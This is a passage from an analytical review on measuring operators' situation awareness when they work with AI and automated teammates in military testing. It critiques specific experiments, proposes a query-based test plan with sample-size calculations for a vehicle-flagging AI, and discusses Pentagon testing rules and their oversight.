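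The National Academies also suggest that an AI may need models of its own performance and of its human teammates. They call the first "AI self-awareness" and say the term implies no form of consciousness. Testers can measure errors in both models. They can compare the AI's estimate of how many vehicles it misses with the number it actually misses. They can also check what it records about the operator. For example, the AI may log that she has seen a flag because it appeared on her screen, while an eye tracker shows that she was looking elsewhere. An AI with that error might not repeat a warning she needed.

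### Awareness spread across the system

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues argue that awareness is distributed across the whole system of people and devices and doesn't have to be held by one person. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a firefighter with a handheld gas analyser. The analyser measures the gas and indicates that the level could be harmful, so the firefighter decides to leave. His commander sees him pause in the doorway, concludes that the crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles. The crew gets out even though the commander never learns the reading.

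On this view, teammates need compatible awareness more than identical awareness, because they have different jobs. One teammate's awareness can make up for gaps in another's. People may also need "meta-SA", which is Stanton, Stewart and colleagues' term for knowing who or what has a piece of information. An operator who can't say how many vehicles are on the southern road but knows which video would show them has some meta-SA.

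The idea that a gas analyser has awareness is controversial. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues make the more modest claim that devices hold information relevant to the situation. A tester can accept this without deciding whether to call it "awareness", because a device's readings affect what the team does either way.

Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *State-of-Science* (2017), also question the use of ground truth. Experts simplify, so a good mental picture may match the details of the world less closely than a poor one, and different pictures may lead to equally good results. They accept that fixed standards suit some tasks, such as a pilot's checks before take-off, and recommend choosing an individual, team or system model to fit the problem. The objection is less persuasive for facts that would change a decision, such as whether the southern road is empty.

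In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley replies that critics of her three-level model misunderstand it. The definition of team SA offers a more practical reply to the distributed view. A person who has to intervene needs the relevant knowledge at that moment, and it does not help her if only a device or a colleague has it. The firefighters were safe because the warning reached someone who could order them out in time.

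The crash of Air France flight 447, which Stanton, Salmon and colleagues use to support a system view, also supports this reply. Ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed, so the automation lost that information and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not know why it had disconnected, what control inputs the aircraft needed, or that the aircraft had stalled and was falling rapidly. A study of the whole system can trace how the loss of one measurement spread. But once the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had to recover the aircraft, and they lacked the knowledge to do it.

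The two views lead testers to collect different data. Researchers who take the distributed view study how information moves. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues observed Royal Navy crews in a simulated frigate operations room, sitting behind an officer and listening to the radio exchanges. They interviewed an expert about the important decisions, extracted the knowledge involved, and drew networks showing how the pieces were related and when the crew used each one. A similar analysis of a radar aircraft, *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System* (2008), found that the location of awareness changed with the phase of the air battle.

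| View | What testers measure | Example in the vehicle mission |
|---|---|---|
| Individual SA | One person's answers against the ground truth | Does the operator know about the southern vehicles? |
| Team SA | Each member's answers against the needs of that role | Does the commander also know enough to decide about the bridge? |
| Shared SA | Correct answers that members have in common on shared needs | Do both expect thirty vehicles? |
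| Distributed SA | Which people and devices hold each piece of information, and when it passes between them | Where does the information about the southern road get stuck? |

Networks of this kind are useful for finding where to fix a system. According to an article in the aviation magazine HindSight (winter 2021–22), designers often fail to consider what information automation needs and what it has to pass on to people. But a network drawn from interviews and radio traffic does not show whether a particular operator had understood a fact by a particular time, so testers still have to ask the operator.

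Testers can combine the approaches by giving each important fact a deadline. The leading southern vehicle will reach the bridge at 10:30, and the second drone takes ten minutes to fly there, so the operator has to know about the vehicle by 10:20. Suppose the camera records the vehicle at 10:02, the AI does not flag it, and the operator opens the southern video at 10:25. The log would show that the information took 23 minutes to get from the camera to the operator. A query at 10:20 would show that she did not know about the vehicle when she needed to launch the drone.

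## What experiments with automated and AI teammates have found

The first experiments on awareness and automation, in the 1990s, tested whether people lose track of a situation when a machine takes over part of their work. More recent experiments, with robot swarms, patrol robots and simple AI teammates, mostly test interfaces or training. In several of them, the measurements do not fully support the published conclusion about SA.

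### Whether more automation lowers awareness

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris reported an experiment in which an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from experts) helped people with a navigation task and then failed. People had lower SA when they worked with the automation, and low SA was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much SA they lost depended largely on how much control they kept. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost SA because their work shifted from active to passive. In the vehicle-flagging mission, an operator has to think about where vehicles could be hiding if she searches the video herself, but only has to decide whether each flag is right if she checks flags.

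Later researchers tried to find out whether this happens generally. They rank systems by degree of automation (DOA). Software with a low degree might only filter or interpret information, while software with a high degree might also choose an action and carry it out. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. This is the prediction that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but leaves people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when it fails.

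Their main evidence is their own 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, eleven of which measured SA. As automation increased, SA fell in five studies, showed no clear change in four and rose in two. The average rank correlation was −.29, where −1 would mean that SA always fell as automation increased. This was only just significant (p = .049) on a one-tailed test, which can detect only a fall. A two-tailed test, which seems fairer because two studies found a rise, would have given a p-value of about .10.

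The meta-analysis also counted very different measures as SA: query scores, self-ratings such as SART, and errors such as following the automation's wrong advice. Its average therefore mixes actual SA, perceived SA and performance, so it can't show how much less operators knew.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), one of the two studies in which SA rose, compared several ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer. SA had a rank correlation of .60 with the degree of automation, but workload rose too.

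The meta-analysis is better known for a more specific finding, that the harm is greatest when automation goes from informing people to choosing actions for them. The evidence for this is thin. Six studies included this change, and only two of them seem to have measured how people performed after the automation failed. Three measured SA, and it fell in only one. With stronger evidence, the finding would be a useful rule for testers, because it separates software that flags vehicles from software that also decides where to send the drone.

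### The nuclear control room dispute

Most participants in those 18 studies were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, instead tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews carried out procedures with different degrees of computer support. Their SA rose with more automation, and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about predictions based on simple tasks.

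Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. Their best objection is that the experiment did not test the lumberjack prediction, which is about what happens when the support itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed to close while the software that supported the crew kept working. Software that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a faulty valve.

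Wickens and colleagues also object to the SA measure, which tested whether operators knew which plant measurements were most important at a given moment. They think it partly captured general knowledge of the plant, because an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. This is a serious problem for a claim about SA, since a SAGAT query would have asked for the valve's position.

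Two of their other objections are less convincing. They suggest that the experiment had too few crews, with eight in each ordering of the conditions. That could explain why no effect on failure performance appeared, but not why SA rose. They also argue that Jamieson and Skraaning should have given more weight to the operators' own ratings, in which operators reported feeling further out of the loop with more automation. These ratings measure perceived SA. They are a good reason to ask further questions, but they don't outweigh even an imperfect measure of what the operators knew.

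The underlying disagreement is about whether results from simple tasks carry over to complex ones. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers should build up knowledge from each complex setting instead of predicting from general rules. If they are right, their own result may not carry over from control rooms to drone operations either. Wickens and colleagues reasonably call the question open. Testers have good reason to check whether more automation lowers SA in a particular system, but not to assume that it does.

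### Interfaces for swarms and autonomous vehicles

In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) had 31 people guide twenty simulated robots towards a target. The robots followed a signal that grew stronger near the target, but they could not detect hazards that would disable them. Participants received messages about the hazards, marked the hazards on a tablet and could redirect robots by swiping. Each person did six five-minute searches, two with each of three kinds of hazard. The researchers paused every search twice for SAGAT, asking 28 questions in all about the robots, the hazards and the time left, and gave participants SART at the end of each search.

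In the second round of searches, people with higher SAGAT scores got their robots closer to the target (the correlation between score and final distance was −.61). SART scores had no significant correlation with distance. The SAGAT questions covered all three levels of SA, so they are a reasonable basis for saying that people who knew more also did better.

The true correlation may be weaker than −.61. The researchers concentrated on the second round partly because it contained more significant correlations, and choosing data that way tends to exaggerate an effect. Success may also have made the questions easier to answer. If most of the robots have gathered around the target, a participant can say where they are without having followed them closely.

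Wattearachchi and colleagues report a correlation of −.51 between SAGAT and SART, which would mean that people who knew more rated their awareness lower, but they write that people who knew more also rated themselves higher. Their other results fit either version, so the study can't be used as evidence that the two measures agree or disagree until the researchers correct the number or the text.

They also conclude that people could learn the interface, because performance improved with practice, but it clearly improved for only one kind of hazard. The median distance from the target fell from 7.8 to 2.5 metres when hazards appeared at random, but rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres when hazards moved around. Total SAGAT and SART scores did not change significantly in either case. Everyone used the same interface, so the experiment can't show whether it gave people better SA than another design would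 have.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared interfaces but measured SA only with SART. Eighteen postgraduates and research staff monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. They used screens alone, a vest whose vibrations indicated where each vehicle was coming from, with the screens off, or both together.

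SART scores were higher with the vest than with the screens alone. The researchers conclude that vibration by itself is enough for hazard awareness, but their data show only that people felt more aware. Because SART subtracts demand, the ratings for the drone also show where the increase came from.

| Part of the SART score | Average rating, screens only | Average rating, vest only | Effect on the total |
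|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (three items) | 4.30 | 4.95 | +1.95 |
| Supply of attention (four items) | 5.09 | 5.17 | +0.32 |
| Demand on attention (three items) | 5.76 | 4.67 | +3.27 |
| Total score | 15.98 | 21.52 | +5.54 |

Almost 60 percent of the increase in SA came from lower demand. With the screens off, people had less to look at and found the situation less demanding, which raises SA under the formula. Ratings of understanding, averaged over the car and the drone, were significantly higher with both the vest and the screens than with the screens alone, but not significantly higher with the vest alone (p = .092).

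Wang and colleagues could have tested actual SA, because after each encounter the participants said how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order. The simulation had set all three, so the answers could be checked, but the researchers do not report how many were right. If they still have the answers, scoring them would show whether people with the vest knew more or only felt that they did.

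The vest also never missed a vehicle. If its software had failed to detect one, a participant with blank screens could not have known the vehicle was there and would probably have rated her awareness just as highly. To find out whether such a vest is safe to rely on, testers would need to include some trials in which it misses a hazard.

### Training people to work with a machine

Teams use after-action reviews to learn from a mission, but robots can't explain in the review why they acted as they did. Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) therefore built a replay tool that makes the robots' behaviour easier to follow, described in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*. The tool outlines each vehicle in a colour that shows whether it was driving itself, slowing, stopped or under human control. It also colours the hazards and shows what the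 operator was doing with the controls.

The researchers tested the tool on 66 people, mostly young adults, who supervised two simulated ground vehicles. The vehicles drove themselves but stopped for help at serious hazards. They also flagged parked vehicles as targets, sometimes wrongly, and the operator had to correct the mistakes. After a first mission, each person reviewed it using the new tool, an ordinary screen recording or a spoken description. They then did a second mission on a new map. Each mission paused five times, each time for three SAGAT questions about each vehicle, for a maximum score of 30 points.

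SA scores rose by an average of 19 percent with the tool, 20 percent with the spoken description and 10 percent with the screen recording, and the differences were far from significant (p = .64). These results do not support the abstract's claim that the tool improved SA more than the other reviews did. They also don't prove that the tool is useless, because improvement varied so much from person to person that, with about 22 people in each group, the experiment would usually have missed a difference of less than about 35 percentage points.

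The claim seems to rest on the 28 people who had below-average SA in the first mission. Their scores rose by 72 percent with the tool, 42 percent with the description and 22 percent with the recording. The difference between the groups was not significant either (p = .10), and each group had only nine or ten people. Percentages also make gains from a low starting point look large. A six-point gain is a 75 percent improvement for someone who starts at 8 points, but a 25 percent improvement for someone who starts at 24. The result is still worth following up in an experiment that recruits people with low SA from the start.

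Across all three groups, the average SA score rose from 22 to 24 (p = .05). Dallas and colleagues say they compared each person's two scores, but their figures fit a test that treats the two missions as separate groups of people. That test is usually less sensitive, so the improvement may be clearer than the p-value suggests. It might still have come from practice, because nobody did the second mission without a review.

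*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to introduce people to an AI before a mission. The sixty participants were students and university staff who played video games. Each flew a simulated aircraft alongside one controlled by an AI, which followed fixed rules about which targets to approach. Twenty first read a six-page description of those rules and of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, twenty did a practice round with it, and twenty had neither. They then flew four rounds of four minutes each.

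Bowers and colleagues stopped every round three times and asked four SAGAT questions at each stop, for a total of 48 per person. The questions covered only where the two aircraft were and how much damage each had taken. They report that situation awareness was "similar" in the three groups but give no scores.

These questions could hardly have detected what the training was meant to change, because everyone could see both aircraft on the map whether or not they knew how the AI chose its targets. A question such as "Which target will the AI fly to next?" would have been more likely to show a difference. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that the training had no obvious effect on people's knowledge of position and damage.

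A separate quiz at the end did test knowledge of the AI, with three questions about what it would do in a given situation. The average scores were 1.85 for people who had read the description, 1.84 for those who had practised and 1.50 for those who had no introduction. The differences were not significant (p = .37), and three questions are too few to measure anyone's knowledge well. If each question had two choices, as the published example does, the group with no introduction did no better than guessing.

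The quiz also tested people's mental models of the AI, not their SA, because it came after the mission and used invented situations. Still, reading the description or practising made people more likely to give the AI the dangerous job of identifying weapons, which made sense because its aircraft was harder to damage. This suggests they had learned something useful that the SAGAT questions did not cover.

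### Real buildings and simulated ones

A simulation is much easier to freeze than a real mission, so testers need to know whether results from simulations carry over to real missions. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, ran the same mission both ways. Participants had to guard computer servers in two university buildings and keep them from overheating. Patrol robots helped by sending an alert when they detected an intruder. Fourteen people walked around the real buildings, and fourteen moved a character through a copy of them on a screen.

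Each person did three fifteen-minute missions. The researchers stopped each mission four times, each time asking two SAGAT questions about the present situation and what would happen next. In the last mission, the two groups' scores were almost the same (p = .84), and the researchers describe SA as comparable.

The experiment was too small to show that. With fourteen people in each group, it was likely to detect only a very large difference, of about 1.1 standard deviations. The gap between the groups may also have changed from one mission to the next (p = .053).

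The groups also worked differently: people in the real buildings mostly stayed in a monitoring room, where a screen showed the robots' video and the server temperatures, while people in the simulation more often went out on patrol. The researchers do not mention hiding the displays when they stopped a mission. If the monitoring screen stayed visible, some people in the real buildings could have read the answers from it, so the groups' similar scores might not mean that they were equally aware of the situation.

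SA predicted performance in the simulation but not in the real buildings. Dallas and colleagues suggest that patrolling required anticipating trouble, while success from the monitoring room depended more on walking speed. This is plausible, but the researchers needed to test the difference between the groups directly, because a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other do not show that they differ. One coefficient for the real buildings was −1.85, which would be unusually large for a standardised coefficient and suggests that the model was unstable with so few people.

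### Supervising language-model agents

Very few published experiments, if any, put factual queries to people while they supervise AI agents based on language models, for instance in programming or computer security. This is a major gap, because such agents can do long pieces of work with little supervision. Answers to some queries should be easy to check. In programming, a tester could stop the work, ask the supervisor which files the agent has changed and whether its tests passed, and compare the answers with the logs. Answers about why the agent made a change would be harder to check, for the same reasons as with other AI systems.

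*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test software that learns how experts make decisions and estimates how reliable its own advice is. The researchers first measured how people perform without it. Thirty-five people, most of them students, completed four twelve-minute scenarios, one of them for training. In each, they sorted thirty ships and other contacts into friendly, uncertain and suspect. Afterwards they took a version of QUASA, the true-or-false test with confidence ratings.

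Participants classified about 81 percent of the contacts correctly but judged only 57 to 67 percent of the statements correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. The task probably explains much of the difference. Participants could classify a contact by counting its suspicious features on the screen, without remembering other contacts or working out what was happening overall. They also judged the statements only at the end of each scenario, so forgetting may have lowered their scores. On average they were overconfident by 0.08 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

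These results give the researchers a baseline, but they don't yet show anything about working with AI. If people classify 90 percent of contacts correctly with the software and still judge only 60 percent of the statements correctly, the software will have improved their decisions without improving their awareness. None of the five recent experiments with robots and AI teammates included people who did the same task without the machine, so none can show whether the machine raised or lowered SA.

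### Short missions with simple machines

| Experiment | Participants | Time on missions | What the machine did | SA measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wattearachchi and colleagues | 31 adults | 30 minutes | Twenty robots followed a signal | SAGAT and SART |
| Dallas and colleagues, replay tool | 66 people from two universities | At least 22 minutes | Two vehicles drove themselves and flagged targets | SAGAT |
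| Bowers and colleagues | 60 students and staff | Up to 16 minutes | One aircraft chose targets by fixed rules | SAGAT on position and damage |
| Dallas and colleagues, real and virtual buildings | 28 adults, mostly in their twenties | 45 minutes | Robots patrolled set routes and sent alerts | SAGAT |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 postgraduates and research staff | 18 brief trials | A car or drone drove or flew itself | SART only |

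These experiments provide little evidence that any particular interface improves actual SA. The study of self-driving cars by Kenny and colleagues provides stronger evidence, because people who saw the AI's explanations answered more queries correctly than people who did not. The experiments also show that a short introduction can change how people use a simple machine, but not that one kind of training produces better SA than another. None of the five compared different degrees of automation, so they don't help resolve the lumberjack dispute.

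The missions, at 16 or even 45 minutes, were also too short to reproduce one of the main dangers of automation. An operator may check an AI carefully in her first hour but hardly at all once it has gone three months without an obvious mistake. Short sessions can also make SA look worse than it would be in regular use, because people are still learning the controls.

The machines were simple enough for a person to learn their main rules quickly. Bowers and colleagues described their AI in six pages, but most participants found its formulas for choosing priorities too complex to use during the game. An AI that has learned its behaviour from data may have no such rules. People who work with one have to judge from experience where it is likely to fail, and they see few failures in a short mission.

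Testing students instead of trained operators could affect the results in either direction. Professionals know better than students what to look for, so they might notice sooner that an AI has missed something. But they may also rely more on familiar patterns, or have used similar software for so long that they no longer check it. The nuclear control room experiment shows why researchers should test professionals, even though its SA measure was open to criticism.

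The choice of queries is the easiest problem for testers to correct. Questions about position and damage are easy to write and score, but participants can answer them by reading the display, without knowing what the machine has missed.

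## What a rigorous measurement needs and how to plan one

Good queries take time and specialists to write, and a test team that has neither may use a survey instead. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) addressed this problem in its April 2024 guidance on testing how people work with AI-enabled systems. The guidance is one of four frameworks that CDAO (2024) announced the following month. The others cover the AI model, its integration with other components, and operational testing.

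The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to use measures of SA that go beyond self-report, because a survey captures only perceived SA. It also advises against committing to such measures in a test strategy unless the project will get adequate resources for them.

The second sentence guards against misleading results, which would be worse than not measuring SA. If a plan promises to measure SA and the money runs out, the testers may report survey ratings under the heading "situation awareness", and a commander will read them as evidence of what operators knew. But the advice also gives a manager who would rather not know a reason not to measure SA. A strategy that leaves out actual SA should therefore say so and name the decisions that will be made without that measurement.

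The distinction predates 2024. Slides by Pinelis (2021) on an earlier Pentagon framework listed situational awareness with the note "Perceived vs. Actual".

### Linking records of the same person

According to the guidebook, CDAO lists behavioural tests, surveys and interviews as ways to measure how people work with an AI. The results are more useful if testers can link each person's data from all three methods to the outcome of that person's mission. This requires an operator code, a mission number and a time on every record.

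Suppose two operators each report only the twelve flagged vehicles out of thirty. One answered the queries about the southern road wrongly, rated her understanding at 18 out of 21 and never opened the southern video. In the interview, she said she had assumed the AI was finding everything because every flag was right. The other knew there were eighteen vehicles on the southern road and rated his understanding at 12. He had opened the southern video early on, but thought he could report only vehicles the AI had flagged. The first operator needs better information about the AI's misses, and the second needs a different reporting rule. Testers who had only averages would see half of the southern queries answered correctly and an understanding score of 15, which describes neither operator.

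Linked records can also show how conditions affect results through awareness. For example, when trees hide vehicles from the AI, operators know about fewer vehicles and so report fewer. With twenty operators, though, a correlation of .30 between knowledge and reporting would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.16 to .66. Linked records are therefore better for explaining individual failures than for estimating how much SA matters in general.

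Operators should fill in the survey right after each mission, but researchers should interview them only after the last one, because operators could learn from earlier interview questions where to look in the next mission.

### Practice in operational tests

Green and colleagues say operational tests rely on surveys because testers do not agree on what SA is and because it is hard to measure under the combat realism that such tests require. Queries usually need a pause, or at least an accurate record of events soon after the mission, but an operational test is meant to let the mission run. They give no count of tests, so their account rests on professional experience. It fits a wider complaint in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) that testing has focused on the technical product and not on how it is integrated with its operators.

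Surveys also take less effort than queries, which testers have to tailor to each role, system and mission. Green and colleagues think queries are worth the effort when a system should affect situation awareness.

The conflict with realism is easier to resolve if testers do not leave all the measurement to the final operational test, usually the last chance to find a problem before the system enters service. They can run queries in a simulator during development, while designers can still change the display, and repeat a smaller set in a short separate exercise alongside the operational test. Giving the same survey in the simulator, the exercise and the operational test would show whether operators at least found the simulated missions comparable with the real ones.

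### What the measurement needs

| Resource | What it provides | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task analyst and several experts | The list of what operators need to know | Queries cover only what the screen shows |
| Representative operators | Results that apply to the people who will use the system | Scores reflect unusual skill or inside knowledge |
| Simulator or short separate exercise | Missions that testers can stop safely | Only surveys and indirect evidence remain |
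| Logs of the world and the AI on one clock | Correct answers for the moment of each query | Nobody can mark "twelve vehicles" wrong |
| Tested query bank | Questions that people understand and that vary in difficulty | Bad wording looks like poor SA |
| Training trials | Familiarity with the system and the pauses | Early mistakes reflect unfamiliar controls |
| Baseline system | A score to compare with | Nobody can tell whether the AI raised or lowered SA |
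| Statistical help | The number of operators, the order of missions and the analysis | The test misses real differences or finds false ones |

Operators are often the hardest resource to get, and a project may offer its own staff instead. The Department of Defense advises against using engineers, contractors or "golden" crews to assess training, and the same caution applies to measuring SA. For example, an engineer who helped build the AI knows that it misses vehicles under trees, but a typical operator may not.

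Testers need to arrange to get the AI's logs before anyone signs the contract. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that vendors may call important data proprietary and refuse to share them. It recommends building instruments into a system to record what the system perceives and how it decides, but notes that this requires specialised engineering and can produce more data than testers can handle. SA queries often need only a small log containing every flag with its time and confidence score, the video the AI was processing, and the software version.

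A study needs a baseline, even though measuring one takes up operators' time without testing the new system. A score of 60 percent means little alone, since it depends on how hard the queries are. Green and colleagues recommend comparing a system designed to improve SA with the one it replaces. They cite a 1988 study by Endsley in which an objective SA test showed that upgraded avionics helped operators find enemy aircraft.

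### A plan for the vehicle-flagging AI

Suppose testers want to know whether operators know more or less with the vehicle-flagging AI than with their current software, which shows the same video without flags. Each operator uses both systems, and half start with the AI. Each scenario has an open road where the AI finds nearly every vehicle, a wooded road where it misses most of them, and an empty road. The roads change position between missions so that operators cannot learn to expect misses in one area, such as the south. Each scenario appears equally often with each system, in case some scenarios are easier.

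Each operator flies three missions with each system. Two of the missions stop twice each for SAGAT queries, and each stop lasts two minutes and has twelve queries. The third mission runs without stops to measure how people perform undisturbed.

| Part of the session | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Briefing and practice with both systems, including four practice stops | 60 |
| First system: three 20-minute missions and four stops | 68 |
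| Three short surveys, one after each mission | 9 |
| Break | 30 |
| Second system: three 20-minute missions and four stops | 68 |
| Three short surveys, one after each mission | 9 |
| Interview | 15 |
| Total | 259 |

A session therefore takes about four hours and twenty minutes. One simulator can handle two operators in a long day, so twenty operators need ten days. Each operator answers 48 queries per system, so twenty operators give 960 answers per system. If the testers draw the queries evenly from a pool of 24, each query gets 40 answers per system, within the 30 to 60 that Endsley found sufficient.

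#### How many operators

The main result for each operator is her percentage of correct answers with the AI minus her percentage without it. Answers from the same stop are related, and using one difference per person keeps the analysis from treating them as if they came from separate people.

The number of operators depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how much the differences vary from person to person. A first approximation is

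n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / difference)²

Here SD is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The value 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and 0.84 from choosing 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that exists). For a difference of 10 percentage points and an SD of 15, the formula gives 17.6. The exact calculation raises this to 20 because testers must estimate the SD from the same small sample.

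| Smallest difference to detect | Operators needed if SD is 15 | Operators needed if SD is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 73 | 128 |
| 10 points | 20 | 34 |
| 20 points | 7 | 10 |

Testers need far fewer people if everyone uses both systems. If they gave each system to a separate group, and scores within each group had an SD of 15, they would need about 74 people in total to detect a difference of 10 points.

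The SD of 15 is an assumption, and it depends partly on the number of queries. If an operator has a 60 percent chance of answering each of 48 queries correctly, luck alone gives her score an SD of

100 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 48) = 7.1 points

Chance alone gives the difference between two such scores an SD of 10 points. If the overall SD is 15, real variation in how much the AI helps or harms different people has an SD of about 11. With only 24 queries per system, the SD from chance would be 14 and the overall SD would rise to 18, so the testers would need 28 operators.

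That calculation also matters in the full session, because an average over all the queries can hide the result testers most need. Suppose half of the queries concern what the AI shows and half concern what it misses. Twenty operators might score 21 points higher with the AI on the first half and 5 points lower on the second. Their overall score would be 8 points higher, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 15, and the testers could report that the AI improved SA. But on the facts the AI missed, with an SD of 18, the interval would run from about −13 to 3, so the AI might have made operators considerably worse informed about the vehicles that could surprise them. If that is the main concern, the testers should name the score on those queries as the main result in advance and recruit 28 operators.

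Recruiting a few more people than the calculation requires is sensible, since equipment fails and people drop out. A pilot study with six operators will reveal confusing queries, but it is too small to estimate the SD precisely. If it gave an SD of 15, the true SD could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 37.

### What testers can drop

Dropping the interviews does the least harm, because the scores remain valid, though the testers will have to guess why people went wrong. Dropping the missions without stops saves about 45 minutes per operator, but the testers can no longer claim that the queries had no effect on their performance results. The surveys take only three minutes each and should stay, because the testers need them to learn whether operators realised what they did not know.

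Halving the number of stops, to 24 queries per system, raises the smallest difference that a test with twenty operators can reliably detect from 10 points to about 12. Cutting the number of operators reduces the test's sensitivity more. With eight operators and an SD of 15, the test would detect a true difference of 10 points only 37 percent of the time, and the difference would have to be about 17 points to give the usual 80 percent power. A result of "no significant difference" from such a small test is weak evidence that there is no real difference.

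Omitting the baseline would shorten the session by more than an hour, but the testers could not then say whether the AI had raised or lowered awareness. They could still report that operators knew about, say, 35 percent of the vehicles the AI missed, and compare this figure with a requirement set beforehand.

If the project can't get real operators, students may be good enough to compare two early display designs, but their scores would be weak evidence of how aware trained operators will be in service. Reusing an existing list of queries can also save weeks of interviews, if experts check it against the new mission.

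An independent record of what the AI missed is the only requirement the testers cannot drop, because without it they can only score answers about vehicles the AI flagged. If the project cannot get this record, it should run a survey, report the result as perceived SA, and state that actual SA was not measured.

### Retesting after an update

An update that changes where the AI fails can invalidate the result, but few projects could bring back twenty operators every month to repeat the measurement. According to the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook, frequent changes in an AI's behaviour require more frequent testing, and many projects lack the time, money or staff for it.

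Testers can save effort by matching the size of the retest to the size of the change. They can first run the old and new versions on the same stored video, which needs no operators. If the flags and the display are the same, the earlier result probably still holds. If the AI now misses different vehicles, testers can show operators a set of clips and ask which vehicles the new version will flag. They should repeat the queries during missions if operators predict badly, or if the update changes the display or moves a task from the person to the AI.

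A retest is usually meant to show that SA has not fallen, which requires stating the largest acceptable fall. With an SD of 15, about 16 operators using both versions would give an 80 percent chance of ruling out a fall of more than 10 points, if SA has not changed. The testers would check that the one-sided 95 percent confidence limit excludes such a fall.

Unchanged software can also need retesting. The guidebook notes that people often become less engaged as an AI takes over their tasks, and suggests evaluating both the AI and its users after it enters service. Repeating a few missions after six months of ordinary use would show whether operators still look at the unflagged video.

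### Official requirements

The Pentagon's rules on testing AI overlap with SA but don't quite require anyone to measure it. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside the conditions it was expected to handle, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Test strategies must also include a plan for evaluating how people and machines work together.

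These are good reasons to ask operators about the AI. But the procedures do not mention SA by name, and a tester could cover every item on the list without asking what is on the southern road. The manual does list workload, but defines it as how much work the system can handle, so measuring it would not show how burdened the operator is.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which an AI learns from labelled examples. It would cover software that learned to recognise vehicles this way. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, including agents based on language models, until test procedures for them mature.

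The two guidebooks from 2025 are more explicit about SA, but they offer advice, not requirements. The February edition distinguishes SA from mental models and from "boundary awareness" (knowledge of the system's limits), and recommends evaluating each. The September edition, from the Department of Defense, covers autonomous systems and recommends measuring perception, comprehension and projection. It warns that evaluating human-autonomy teams takes more than questionnaires about users' opinions, and that validating SA measures requires a large investment in specialists and infrastructure. However, it excludes decision aids that do not physically act. Strictly speaking, its advice would apply to an AI that steers the drone but not to one that only flags vehicles for a person to check, even though the operator needs SA just as much in both cases.

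All these documents could change quickly. The manual provides for a later update, and both guidebooks say revisions are expected. A project should check the current version of each before citing it in a test plan or contract.

#### Who checks the tests

The manual's rules have less effect if few people are available to enforce them. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual, reviews test plans for the systems on its oversight list. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports on an audit of the office by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active projects on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes for new equipment. The auditors also linked workforce cuts to systems reaching troops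 with undocumented shortfalls in effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

The audit was not about SA or AI in particular. A project that is off the list may still get a good test from its own military service, but an independent reviewer is less likely to notice if the plan relies on a survey alone. A measurement that needs analysts, operators and a simulator is also an obvious candidate for cuts when a test team has to save money.

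Outsiders can now see much less of this work too. According to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), the office removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in August 2026 that transparency about major weapons is one of the office's most important functions. The Pentagon says that the cuts to the office will save money. Without public reports, researchers will find it harder to learn whether testers have moved beyond surveys since Green and colleagues described their practice in 2023. Test teams can limit this loss of information by keeping their queries, scoring rules and anonymous scores in a form that later teams can reuse.

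### Choosing a measure

Green and colleagues base the SA requirement and the choice of measure on the system's purpose. If a system should improve SA, as most command and surveillance systems should, its requirements ought to specify which level of SA will improve and how, and testers should use objective measures. If it has another purpose but might affect SA, the requirement may be only to maintain SA, and an established survey may be enough.

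That last rule is too lenient for AI that filters information, because operators may not notice what they have lost. A better rule is that if the system decides what the operator sees, testers should ask at least some factual queries about what it leaves out, whatever its official purpose.

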